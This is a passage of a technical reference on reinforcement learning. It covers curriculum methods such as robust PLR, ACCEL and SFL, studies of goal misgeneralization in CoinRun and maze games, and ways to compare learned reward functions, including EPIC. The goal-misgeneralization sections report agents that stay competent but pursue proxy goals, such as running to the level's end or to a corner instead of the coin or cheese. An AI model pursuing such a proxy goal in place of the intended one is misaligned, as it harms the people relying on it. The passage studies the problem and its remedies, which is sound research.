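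1. Choose at random between a new level and one from the buffer.
2. If the level is new, let the agent play it, estimate the agent's regret, and store the level if the estimate is high enough. Don't update the policy.
3. If the level comes from the buffer, let the agent play it, update the policy, and revise the estimate.

The reason for skipping updates on new levels comes from a bound. If a share $p$ of training uses regret-maximizing levels and the rest uses random ones, then at equilibrium the policy's largest regret exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

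$$2(B^+-B^-)(1-p),$$

where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and $p=0.5$, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, since regret can't exceed 1 anyway. At $p=0.9$ it is 0.2, and at $p=1$ it is zero.

Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents per method for 250 million steps. Robust PLR solved significantly more of the test mazes than either ordinary PLR or domain randomization. Well before the end of training, both versions of PLR beat the scores that Dennis and colleagues had reported for PAIRED after 3 billion steps. In a car-racing game, tested on 20 tracks copied from Formula One, robust PLR beat ordinary PLR although it trained on only half the experience it collected. PAIRED did badly in this game. Its adversary found simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist, and the protagonist got worse even at easy driving.

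Random search may stop finding useful levels as mazes get larger. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL, a method that edits the levels in the buffer, starting with empty rooms. After the agent trains on a stored level, ACCEL adds or removes a few blocks or moves the goal, estimates the agent's regret on the result, and keeps the new level if the regret is high. Small changes accumulate into complicated mazes. The method relies on similar levels having similar regret, which is often true but can fail when one extra block closes the only path to the goal.

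The hardest test used random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training. Over five seeds with 100 episodes each, ACCEL's agents solved 53% of the mazes and robust PLR's agents solved 25%, while all other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed a left-hand rule, keeping the wall on their left until they reached the goal. This always works when all the walls connect, as they did in this test. But an agent that follows the outer wall can circle forever if the goal stands beside a detached block, so the 53% score doesn't show whether the agents can search mazes in general.

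With a simulated two-legged walker, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible score, almost three times robust PLR's score. Editing explains only part of this result, because starting from easy levels contributed more than it had in the mazes. Like domain randomization, robust PLR and ACCEL can train only on levels that the free parameters describe.

### When the largest regret cannot fall

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that minimax regret can stop an agent's learning too early. Its example mixes ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones. In a T-maze, the goal is on the left or the right, and the agent can't see which. The correct choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The agent can only guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 that training can't reduce.

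The reward in an ordinary maze is 0.9 for success and 0 for failure, so an agent that never solves ordinary mazes has a regret of at most 0.9 on them. Its largest regret is 1, which comes from the T-mazes, whether or not it can solve ordinary mazes, so both kinds of agent are equally good by the minimax regret criterion. An adversary that maximizes regret keeps presenting T-mazes, and the agent hardly ever practises on the mazes where it could improve.

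Beukman and colleagues break the tie between minimax regret policies by repeating the game. After finding one such policy, they fix its behaviour in every situation that can arise in the levels the adversary has chosen. They then minimize the largest regret over the remaining levels and repeat the process. They prove that each repetition preserves the original minimax regret guarantee and never increases the largest regret on the levels still to be covered. Their algorithm, ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions), approximates this by using several buffers of levels in turn. Each new buffer excludes levels that look to the agent exactly like those in an earlier buffer.

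A game with 64 levers, one of them correct, shows the difference between Robust PLR and ReMiDi. In some levels the agent sees which lever is correct, and the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In the rest the answer is hidden, and the rewards are 10 and −10. Guessing then earns about −9.7 on average when 10 was possible, a regret of 19.7. Where the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Robust PLR, given the exact regret, trained its agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed even when it could see the answer. ReMiDi's agent always chose correctly when it could see the answer. When the answer was hidden, both agents were right about once in 64 tries, which is as good as guessing gets.

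Beukman and colleagues built these games to produce the problem, and they concede that it has not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. One policy can often do well in every level of those benchmarks, so regret can fall to zero. Inaccurate regret estimates also make an adversary less likely to keep choosing the same levels. In another of their experiments, the adversary could blindfold the agent. Robust PLR trained the agent almost entirely on blindfolded levels, but the agent still solved many ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could do this exactly in their games, but it may be impractical elsewhere.

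### What the regret estimates measure

Robust PLR and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the agent's own record. One common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in a level, $R_{\max}$, and subtracts the return $V(s_t)$ that the agent's network predicts, averaged over the steps of an episode:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\right).$$

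Another estimate, positive value loss, averages how far results exceed the network's predictions and counts shortfalls as zero. Both estimates rely on accurate predictions, which are hard to make when the agent sees only a small part of the maze. If an agent reliably earns 0.95 in a level but its network predicts 0.6, maximum Monte Carlo gives the level a score of 0.35, although the agent has almost nothing left to learn there. A solvable level that the agent has never solved has an $R_{\max}$ of 0, so it scores no higher than an impossible one.

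In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these estimates on 2,500 levels of JaxNav, a simulation of robots that navigate with distance sensors. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the agent's success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent could already solve. Positive value loss was weakly related to how much the agent could still learn, but so noisy that it often gave high scores to mastered levels too.

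Rutherford and colleagues propose using learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, the chance of a success to learn from multiplied by the room for improvement. With a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it differs from true regret as follows:

| Level | Agent's success rate | True regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% | 0 | 0 |
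| Solvable | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Solvable | 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solvable | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Solvable | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Solvable | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Sampling For Learnability (SFL) typically runs the agent on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It then trains the agent for a while on an equal mix of these and new random levels before rebuilding the collection.

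To compare methods, Rutherford and colleagues sampled 10,000 solvable levels and ran each agent ten times on every one. They then reran each agent on the small percentage of levels where it did worst, because some of those results could have been bad luck. Most methods performed about equally well on the usual hand-designed mazes, but when each agent was tested on its own worst levels, SFL's agents did significantly better than the rest. In single-robot JaxNav, too, the methods had similar success rates over all levels and differed on the worst ones. Hand-designed tests are still useful because the sampled levels come from a random generator, which rarely produces elaborate mazes.

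The team also trained agents in JaxNav with a version of true regret, using only solvable levels, and they performed about as well as agents trained with SFL. This supports minimax regret as a goal and suggests that the problem is how regret is estimated. When unsolvable levels were allowed, the same score worked badly because it did not distinguish impossible levels from those the agent had yet to solve.

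Learnability doesn't fully solve the T-maze problem. An agent that guesses succeeds half the time, so T-mazes get the highest possible learnability, 0.25, even though practice can't help. The random half of SFL's training would still include ordinary mazes, so learning would probably not stall completely. Rutherford and colleagues limit the method to tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the environment. The method also needs many extra episodes to measure success rates, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

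### Comparisons since 2025

Recent work has not produced a stable ranking of the methods. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares them on four-legged robots, and the question in its title also applies to ACCEL's results with the walker. In two sets of results, SFL scored at least as high as robust PLR on every measure (e.g. 18.5 against 16.4 and 13.9 against 10.0). It had no clear lead over ACCEL, which scored 15.4 ± 0.8 where SFL scored 13.9 ± 2.3.

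*Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) finds that on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, ACCEL performs better in some test environments and a newer method, SHED, performs better in others.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) varies the task together with the level, so an agent might have to find a key in one maze and a ball in another. When both methods chose tasks independently of levels, agents trained with robust PLR succeeded in 62% of attempts on one hand-designed problem with a red key, compared with 6% for domain randomization. Agents trained with either method almost never succeeded on many of the larger mazes, so results there don't show which method is better.

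## Maze agents that learn to seek the corner instead of the cheese

An agent can find its way through every new maze and still go to the wrong place. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so running to the end earns as much reward as going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin to find out which of the two an agent learns.

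In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or runs into an enemy. Goal misgeneralization can lead to much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause, because the agent can use its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

### The coin that the agent ignores

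Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. In the test levels, they put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The test score alone doesn't show this clearly. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun*, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected the coin in 55.50% of levels because the coin often lay in its path, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it had partly learned to seek the coin. Watching the agent play was more informative. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it.

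Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent had learned to run to the end or just to move right. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, so the wall wasn't its target. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and the critic's predictions were highest just before the wall. A visible coin made no discernible difference to those predictions. The policy and the critic had apparently learned different proxies from the same rewards.

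The team then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and larger shares helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

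Agents needed more variety in training in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in the test wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. All of these remedies also require the developer to suspect already that the position of the coin or cheese matters.

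### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how rare such levels can be before training fails, and whether an adversary can find them without knowing the proxy goal. Its definitions compare the true goal, which the designer rewards, with a proxy goal.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Suppose the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same shortest paths are optimal for both goals, so the level is non-distinguishing. A level with the cheese walled off is also non-distinguishing, because every policy gets zero reward for the true goal there.

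A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the true goal. Most levels with reachable cheese outside the corner qualify, since a mouse can go to the corner and stay there. The definition requires only some such policy because another mouse might happen to pick up the cheese on its way to the corner. This use of "distinguishing level" is narrower than in the earlier sections, but in both, only training on distinguishing levels can penalize a policy for pursuing the proxy optimally.

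The last definition describes how the mix of levels changes between training and deployment. Distinguishing levels make up a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels. The change is dangerous when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1. In the example of Policies A and B at the beginning of this reference, $\alpha$ is 1% and $\beta$ is 90%.

### Why average return can accept the wrong goal

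The first theorem concerns training that maximizes average return over a fixed distribution, as domain randomization does. Assume that returns lie between 0 and 1, and take a policy that pursues the proxy goal in every level. In the non-distinguishing levels, it does as well as the best policy, by definition. In the distinguishing levels, it earns at least 0 and the best policy earns at most 1. Its average return in training therefore falls short of the best by at most

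$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot(1-0)=\alpha .$$

In practice, training stops before it reaches the exact optimum. Suppose it may stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may stop at the proxy policy. In deployment, this policy can fall short of the best by more than $\beta C$, because it can lose more than $C$ in each distinguishing level.

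The mazes in Abdel Sadek's experiments show how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. With a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that takes $d$ steps to the cheese earns $0.999^{d-1}$, which is 0.981 for 20 steps and 0.971 for 30. A mouse that takes ten extra steps in every 20-step maze loses about 0.01. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner also loses about 0.01. But if the cheese is always outside the corner in deployment, the slow mouse still earns 0.97, while the corner-seeking mouse earns almost nothing.

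The theorem shows that an acceptable policy with the wrong goal exists, but not that training will find it. Whether it does depends on the inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and training algorithm to learn some solutions rather than others. The theorem also doesn't guarantee safety when $\alpha$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\varepsilon$ is 2%, a policy can pursue the proxy in a fifth of the distinguishing levels and still be acceptable, and those levels may be common in deployment.

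### Why minimax regret excludes it

The second theorem uses the largest regret instead of the average. If the policy can see the whole level, it can in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible largest regret is 0. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and so is its average regret over any mixture of levels, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are.

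A mouse that goes to the corner and ignores cheese 20 steps away has a regret of 0.98 in that level. Minimax regret training would rule out this mouse even with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, while training on the average could allow it even with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. An adversary that maximizes regret can present the level at any frequency, however rare the level is.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every mixture of levels must be an approximate minimax regret policy. Other training methods might find such a policy, but it would still be an approximate minimax regret policy.

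The guarantee depends on how well the optimization works. Keeping the largest regret to 0.01 is much harder than keeping the average to 0.01, because a detour of eleven steps in a single maze exceeds that limit. The adversary may also choose levels whose regret is up to $\delta$ below the largest, in which case the bound becomes $\varepsilon+\delta$. If it never finds a level with the cheese outside the corner, $\delta$ can be almost 1, which makes the bound useless.

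The bound weakens further when the agent can't see the whole level, because some regret may then be unavoidable under any policy. It grows by the difference between the largest unavoidable regret anywhere in the family and the unavoidable regret in deployment. In the T-mazes described earlier, where the agent has to guess which side the goal is on, the unavoidable regret is 1. If deployment contains only ordinary mazes, which one policy can solve optimally, the unavoidable regret there is 0 and the difference is 1. The theorem then allows a loss of $\varepsilon+1$, more than the 0.9 that an ordinary maze is worth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the repeated minimization proposed by Beukman and colleagues would address this.

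### Three mazes with rare distinguishing levels

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds based on earlier games by Langosco's team. Each is a 13-by-13 maze in which every tile has a 25% chance of containing a wall. The mouse sees the whole maze.

| | Cheese in the Corner | Cheese on a Dish | Keys and Chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| True goal | Reach the cheese | Reach the cheese | Open chests, each of which uses up a key |
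| Proxy goal | Reach the top left corner | Reach the dish | Collect keys as well as chests |
| Usual training level | Cheese in the corner | Cheese and dish on one tile | 3 keys, 10 chests |
| Distinguishing level | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese and dish apart | 10 keys, 3 chests |
| Share at which random training succeeds | About 10% | About 1% | About 10% |

The Keys and Chests classification is approximate. Collecting keys early helps a mouse open chests when keys are scarce, but when there are more keys than chests, going out of its way for every key delays opening them.

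The team trained with $\alpha$ at 0, at 1, and at values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. They compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods from the previous section: robust prioritized level replay (PLR), which stores and replays difficult levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. They trained each policy for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and tested on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

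Domain randomization failed at shares below those in the table's last row. To check that this was goal misgeneralization, the team also measured the return in the usual kind of level and the return on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels. The mice did well on both. They could clearly navigate the mazes, so the low test scores came mainly from going to the wrong place.

Regret-based training usually worked with a smaller share of distinguishing levels than domain randomization needed. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, where domain randomization failed, and some succeeded at even lower shares. The adversaries' level choices support the theoretical explanation. Apart from one failure in Keys and Chests, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution.

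ACCEL did especially well when given the exact regret, succeeding in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. Calculating the exact regret requires the best possible return in each level, which came from a shortest-path algorithm in the two cheese mazes and from checking 21,600 collection orders in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, random training samples about 1.6 million levels in 200 million steps, so at the lowest share it draws roughly 16 from the distinguishing generator. ACCEL generates about as many new levels, but it can store the useful ones and make variants of them. Its edits in these experiments changed walls and moved the mouse but never moved the cheese, so ACCEL had to find a distinguishing level before it could make variants of it.

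The team tested one mouse from each training setup in a single maze, with the cheese in 122 different positions. Better methods and larger shares generally increased the number of positions the mouse could handle, but some mice still failed when the cheese was in certain positions.

An adversary that minimizes return instead of maximizing regret did not help. In Cheese in the Corner, for most values of $\alpha$, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of levels from the usual generator. Mice trained this way did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

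Regret-based training takes longer because it needs extra episodes to estimate regret. In the two cheese mazes, a run took about 80 minutes, compared with 40 for domain randomization. The team trained with domain randomization for much longer in Cheese on a Dish to see whether it could match regret-based training. At a share of 0.1%, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, as expected from the first theorem if longer training reduces $\varepsilon$. At lower shares, even after 1.5 billion steps, it didn't do as well as most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

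The 1% and 10% thresholds are specific to these worlds. In Cheese on a Dish, the team encouraged the mouse to learn the proxy by including six copies of the dish's position in its observation and only one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. So the same $\alpha$ can be harmless or harmful depending on how the observation presents the two goals, a factor the first theorem omits.

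### When the regret estimate misleads the adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a regret estimate similar to maximum Monte Carlo from the previous section. The estimate is the highest return ever achieved in a level minus the current policy's average return there. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Without discounting, each chest is worth 1. In a level with ten keys and three chests, the mouse spends most of its time on keys and opens one chest in every episode. In a level with three keys, it opens two chests in half of its episodes and three in the rest.

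| Level | Best possible | Best so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The adversary discards the first level, the only one that could correct the mouse's goal, and keeps the second. The estimate fails because the mouse has never done well in the first level, where chests are so scarce that it is unlikely to succeed by chance. ACCEL also did worse than robust PLR with the same estimate, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's flexibility became a disadvantage. It can fill its buffer with variants of whatever levels score highly on the estimate, including the wrong ones.

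*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) identifies the same weakness in maximum Monte Carlo. It proposes an estimate called maximised negative advantage, based on results that fall short of the agent's own predictions, and reports that this performs better. The estimate should suit CoinRun, where the critic predicts a high reward near the end wall whether or not the coin is there. An agent that reaches the wall and gets nothing falls short of that prediction, so the level would score highly without any earlier success. The estimate would help less in the invented example if the mouse's network has already learned to expect one chest.

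### Whether the assumptions hold

The second theorem covers only levels that the free parameters can describe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the adversary can produce distinguishing levels for training. They don't assume that anyone knows which levels those are or what the proxy goal is.

In their experiments at $\alpha=0$, regret-based training failed, as did random training, when no training level had the cheese outside the corner and edits couldn't move it. At the same $\alpha$, ACCEL succeeded with either the exact or the estimated regret when its edits could move the cheese to a random tile. The designer had to make the cheese's position editable, but didn't need to know that it was the important parameter.

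In another experiment, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a square region around the corner, while the test placed it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of region. The regret-based methods presented more of the distinguishing levels to the mouse, which sometimes learned to find cheese outside the region too. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it covers only levels within the family.

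The other main assumption is that the reward is correct in rare levels. There is little reason to doubt this in the mazes, where the program checks whether the mouse is on the same tile as the cheese. The assumption is less safe in other environments, because rare situations are often the ones that a designer didn't think about when writing the reward.

Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the corner instead of the cheese in one level out of 1,000. Under random training, a mouse that always goes for the cheese loses only about 0.001 on average, so training puts little pressure on it to change. Under regret-based training, the same mouse has a regret of almost 1 in the faulty levels, and the adversary keeps presenting them until the mouse goes to the corner. The mouse may go to the corner only in the faulty levels if it can recognize them, but if they look like ordinary levels, training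 may push it towards the corner in those as well.

The method therefore amplifies mistakes in the reward as readily as correct information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels. Until then, a developer could inspect the levels that the adversary replays most often, since a faulty reward would do the most harm there.

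### When no training level distinguishes the goals

If $\alpha$ is 0 and no edit can change that, better optimization can't solve the problem, and information about which goal is intended has to come from somewhere else. The first theorem then applies even with $\varepsilon=0$, because a policy that pursues the proxy is exactly optimal in training. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar point in another formal framework. It considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training setting, but in some new setting the best policies for one goal do very badly on the other. If training can return any capable agent that is optimal in the training settings, it can return one that misgeneralizes.

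One source is an expert that the agent can consult during deployment. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,000 levels of CoinRun. They trained the ordinary agent with the coin at the end of the level. The expert was a second agent trained with the coin in random places, and it chose the ordinary agent's next action whenever that agent asked for help.

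The team first let the agent ask for help when it was uncertain, using five measures of uncertainty based on its action probabilities. All five worked better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent rarely asked when it passed the coin in the middle of the level. It mostly asked after it had reached the far wall and found no coin, when it had already made its mistake. In a real task, such as handling chemicals, help at that point could come too late.

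Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that flags observations unlike those in training. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the game than on the raw image. But asking the expert for help at random moments worked about as well as the better detector and significantly better than all five uncertainty measures. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring in the expert early enough to guide the agent to the coin.

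To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to request help. Both did far better than random requests. The program that received the raw image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The program that received only the agent's internal representation requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. It seemed to do so near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin, which fits Langosco's finding that the coin had no visible effect on the critic. An agent can't be uncertain about an object it doesn't represent, so measures of its uncertainty are a poor guide to when it needs help.

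The agent received no penalty for asking for help, although a human expert's time is expensive. The expert also had to learn from levels that are supposed to be unavailable, with the coin in random places. It is a reasonable stand-in for a person who already knows the goal, but the experiment doesn't show where a developer would get an automated expert.

Armstrong and colleagues ask a person only one question, which is about the goal itself. Their agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. An algorithm called ACE compared these observations with the rewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person looked at an example image for each and chose the coin reward. After 100,000 more steps of training on that reward, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared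 with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. Without the human choice, an agent that maximized the average of the two rewards reached 65.42%.

Getting a single answer from a person takes very little effort, but the method needs access to levels like those in deployment before the agent is deployed, though these levels don't need reward labels. The right goal must also be among the candidates. ACE is a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company where two of the paper's authors work. The paper tests it on only one game, so it provides little evidence for the claim that the method could scale to a full solution.

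In one of Langosco's mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it usually followed colour rather than shape. The training reward didn't specify which the designer wanted, so whether this counts as a mistake depends on the designer's intent.

Brown and Young (2026) study such choices in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of coloured shape in a maze, then trained copies of each on a second kind, for a total of 108 agents. They tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although the reward had never ranked the objects. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted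 which object the agent would choose more often.

Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of Langosco's result, so a developer can't assume that agents will always favour the same kind of feature. Agents kept their goals from the first stage after the second, even when it no longer rewarded them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could therefore produce an agent with different preferences.

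Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history alone. It represents the agent's preferences as a few numbers and simulates how training would change them to increase reward. They report good accuracy, including on types of training history the model hadn't seen. The mazes are small and the goals are simple objects, so it isn't clear whether the model would work for more complex tasks. A developer could use an accurate prediction to decide which level to build next, though the prediction wouldn't itself correct the agent's goal.

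## Reward functions that produce the same path through a grid

In the cheese mazes, the reward was correct, but the mouse learned the wrong goal from it. For many tasks, nobody can write a correct reward. It is hard to put into code what makes a driver considerate, for example. Researchers therefore often train a program to learn a reward function from people's demonstrations of the task or their preferences between two attempts. Someone then has to check whether the learned reward is right.

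Researchers usually check a learned reward with the rollout method, in which they train a policy on it and watch what the policy does, or measure the policy's return under the true reward if they have one. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that the policy can do badly even when the reward is correct, because training may have failed, and can do well even when the reward is wrong, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour in any one environment.

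### Two wrong rewards that pass

Suppose an agent can go to state A, B or C, and its user prefers them in that order, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, and running more episodes gives the same result. If A is out of reach in deployment, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. If the true values of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, the agent's regret is 0 when A is available and 9 when it isn't.

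The learned reward was already wrong in the first environment, where it ranked a policy that goes to C above one that goes to B. The rollout method can't show this because it evaluates only the best policy.

In the other example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent crosses a three-by-three grid. One reward function, Cliff, gives a penalty of 1 for the top row and 4 for falling off a cliff. A second, Path, has different values. On a firm floor, where the agent always moves as intended, both rewards have the same optimal policy, which uses the middle row. On a slippery floor, where the agent may slide the wrong way, the optimal policies differ, and under Cliff the agent should take the top row to stay away from the edge.

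If an agent in the middle row falls with probability $p$ on its way across, the risk lowers its expected reward by roughly $4p$. The detour lowers it by 1, so it is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds about 25%. The slipperiness of the floor is a free parameter. An evaluator who trains policies only on the firm floor would conclude that Path and Cliff are interchangeable.

### What behaviour reveals about a reward

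Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, has the same weakness. Researchers have known about the ambiguity since Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), one of the earliest papers on the subject. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

Later methods add a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible reward, and maximum-entropy methods favour rewards whose optimal policies are as random as the demonstrations allow. These rules make the answer definite but add no information about what the demonstrator wanted.

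Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of ambiguity about a demonstrator's reward function. Representational ambiguity comes from rewards that differ only in how they are written, such as one that is exactly twice another, and they consider it superficial. Experimental ambiguity comes from rewards that lead to the same behavior in the observed environment but not in others, and an experimenter can remove it by watching the demonstrator in other environments.

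In the example with three states, there are six possible rankings. Seeing the demonstrator choose A leaves two, and seeing the choice between B and C with A closed leaves one. Amin and Singh show that the number of environments needed grows only as $O(\log(d/\varepsilon))$ if the experimenter chooses them well, where $d$ is the size of the problem and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. They also give a simpler greedy algorithm, which picks each environment to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible. It needs more environments than the best possible choice by a logarithmic factor. In a small maze, it did significantly better than methods that learn from one environment.

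This work was unusual for its time. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) note that most earlier studies inferred rewards from one fixed environment, and that even those with several aimed to copy the observed behaviour rather than handle new tasks. The approach needs an experimenter who can build the chosen environments and a demonstrator who is competent in each of them. It also cannot test conditions that nobody thinks to build, such as a slippery floor.

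### Rewards that differ only on paper

Gleave and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two reward functions directly, without using policies. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't work, because doubling a reward function can change its values a lot without changing the behaviour it leads to. Replacing a reward of 0.001 for some event with a penalty of 0.001 barely changes the values but reverses the effect.

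Potential shaping is another harmless change. A designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each step:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Designers use this to give an agent hints, for example by setting a higher potential nearer the goal. The $\gamma\Phi(s')$ from one step cancels the $-\Phi(s)$ from the next, which is discounted by the same amount, so in a long episode only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. This term is the same for every policy, so the optimal policies don't change, whatever the transition function. Any other addition to the reward changes them for some reward and some transition function.

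Two rewards are therefore equivalent, in Gleave and colleagues' sense, if multiplying one by some positive number $\lambda$ and then adding potential shaping gives the other. A reward and all those equivalent to it form an equivalence class, and a useful distance should be zero between any two rewards in the same class.

### Computing the EPIC distance

Their distance is called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first replaces each reward with a standard member of its class, the canonical reward:

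$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\bar R(s')-\bar R(s)-\gamma\bar R.$$

Here $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward for a step from $s$ to a randomly drawn state, and $\bar R$ is the average when the starting state is random too. Both averages draw the action at random. If shaping raises the potential of $s$, it lowers the reward of every step out of $s$ by the same amount, so the change cancels between the first and third terms. The second term cancels the effect of the potential of $s'$, and the last term removes the constant left over.

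EPIC then compares the two canonical rewards on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution $\mathcal{D}$. If $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between them, the distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Correlation ignores scale, which takes care of $\lambda$.

In a simple example with two states, an agent is either in a hall or in a room, and at each step it chooses where to be next. The discount factor is 0.5. The true reward gives 1 for every step that ends in the room. A shaped version adds a potential of 2 for the room and 0 for the hall. A third reward, the entry reward, gives 1 only for walking from the hall into the room.

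| Step | True | Shaped | Entry | True, canonical | Shaped, canonical | Entry, canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Hall to room | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Room to hall | 0 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| Room to room | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

If both states are equally likely, the shaped reward averages −1 for steps out of the room, 1 for steps out of the hall, and 0 over all steps. Its canonical value in the second row is therefore $2+0.5\times(-1)-1-0=0.5$, the same as for the true reward. The two columns agree in every row, so the distance between these rewards is 0.

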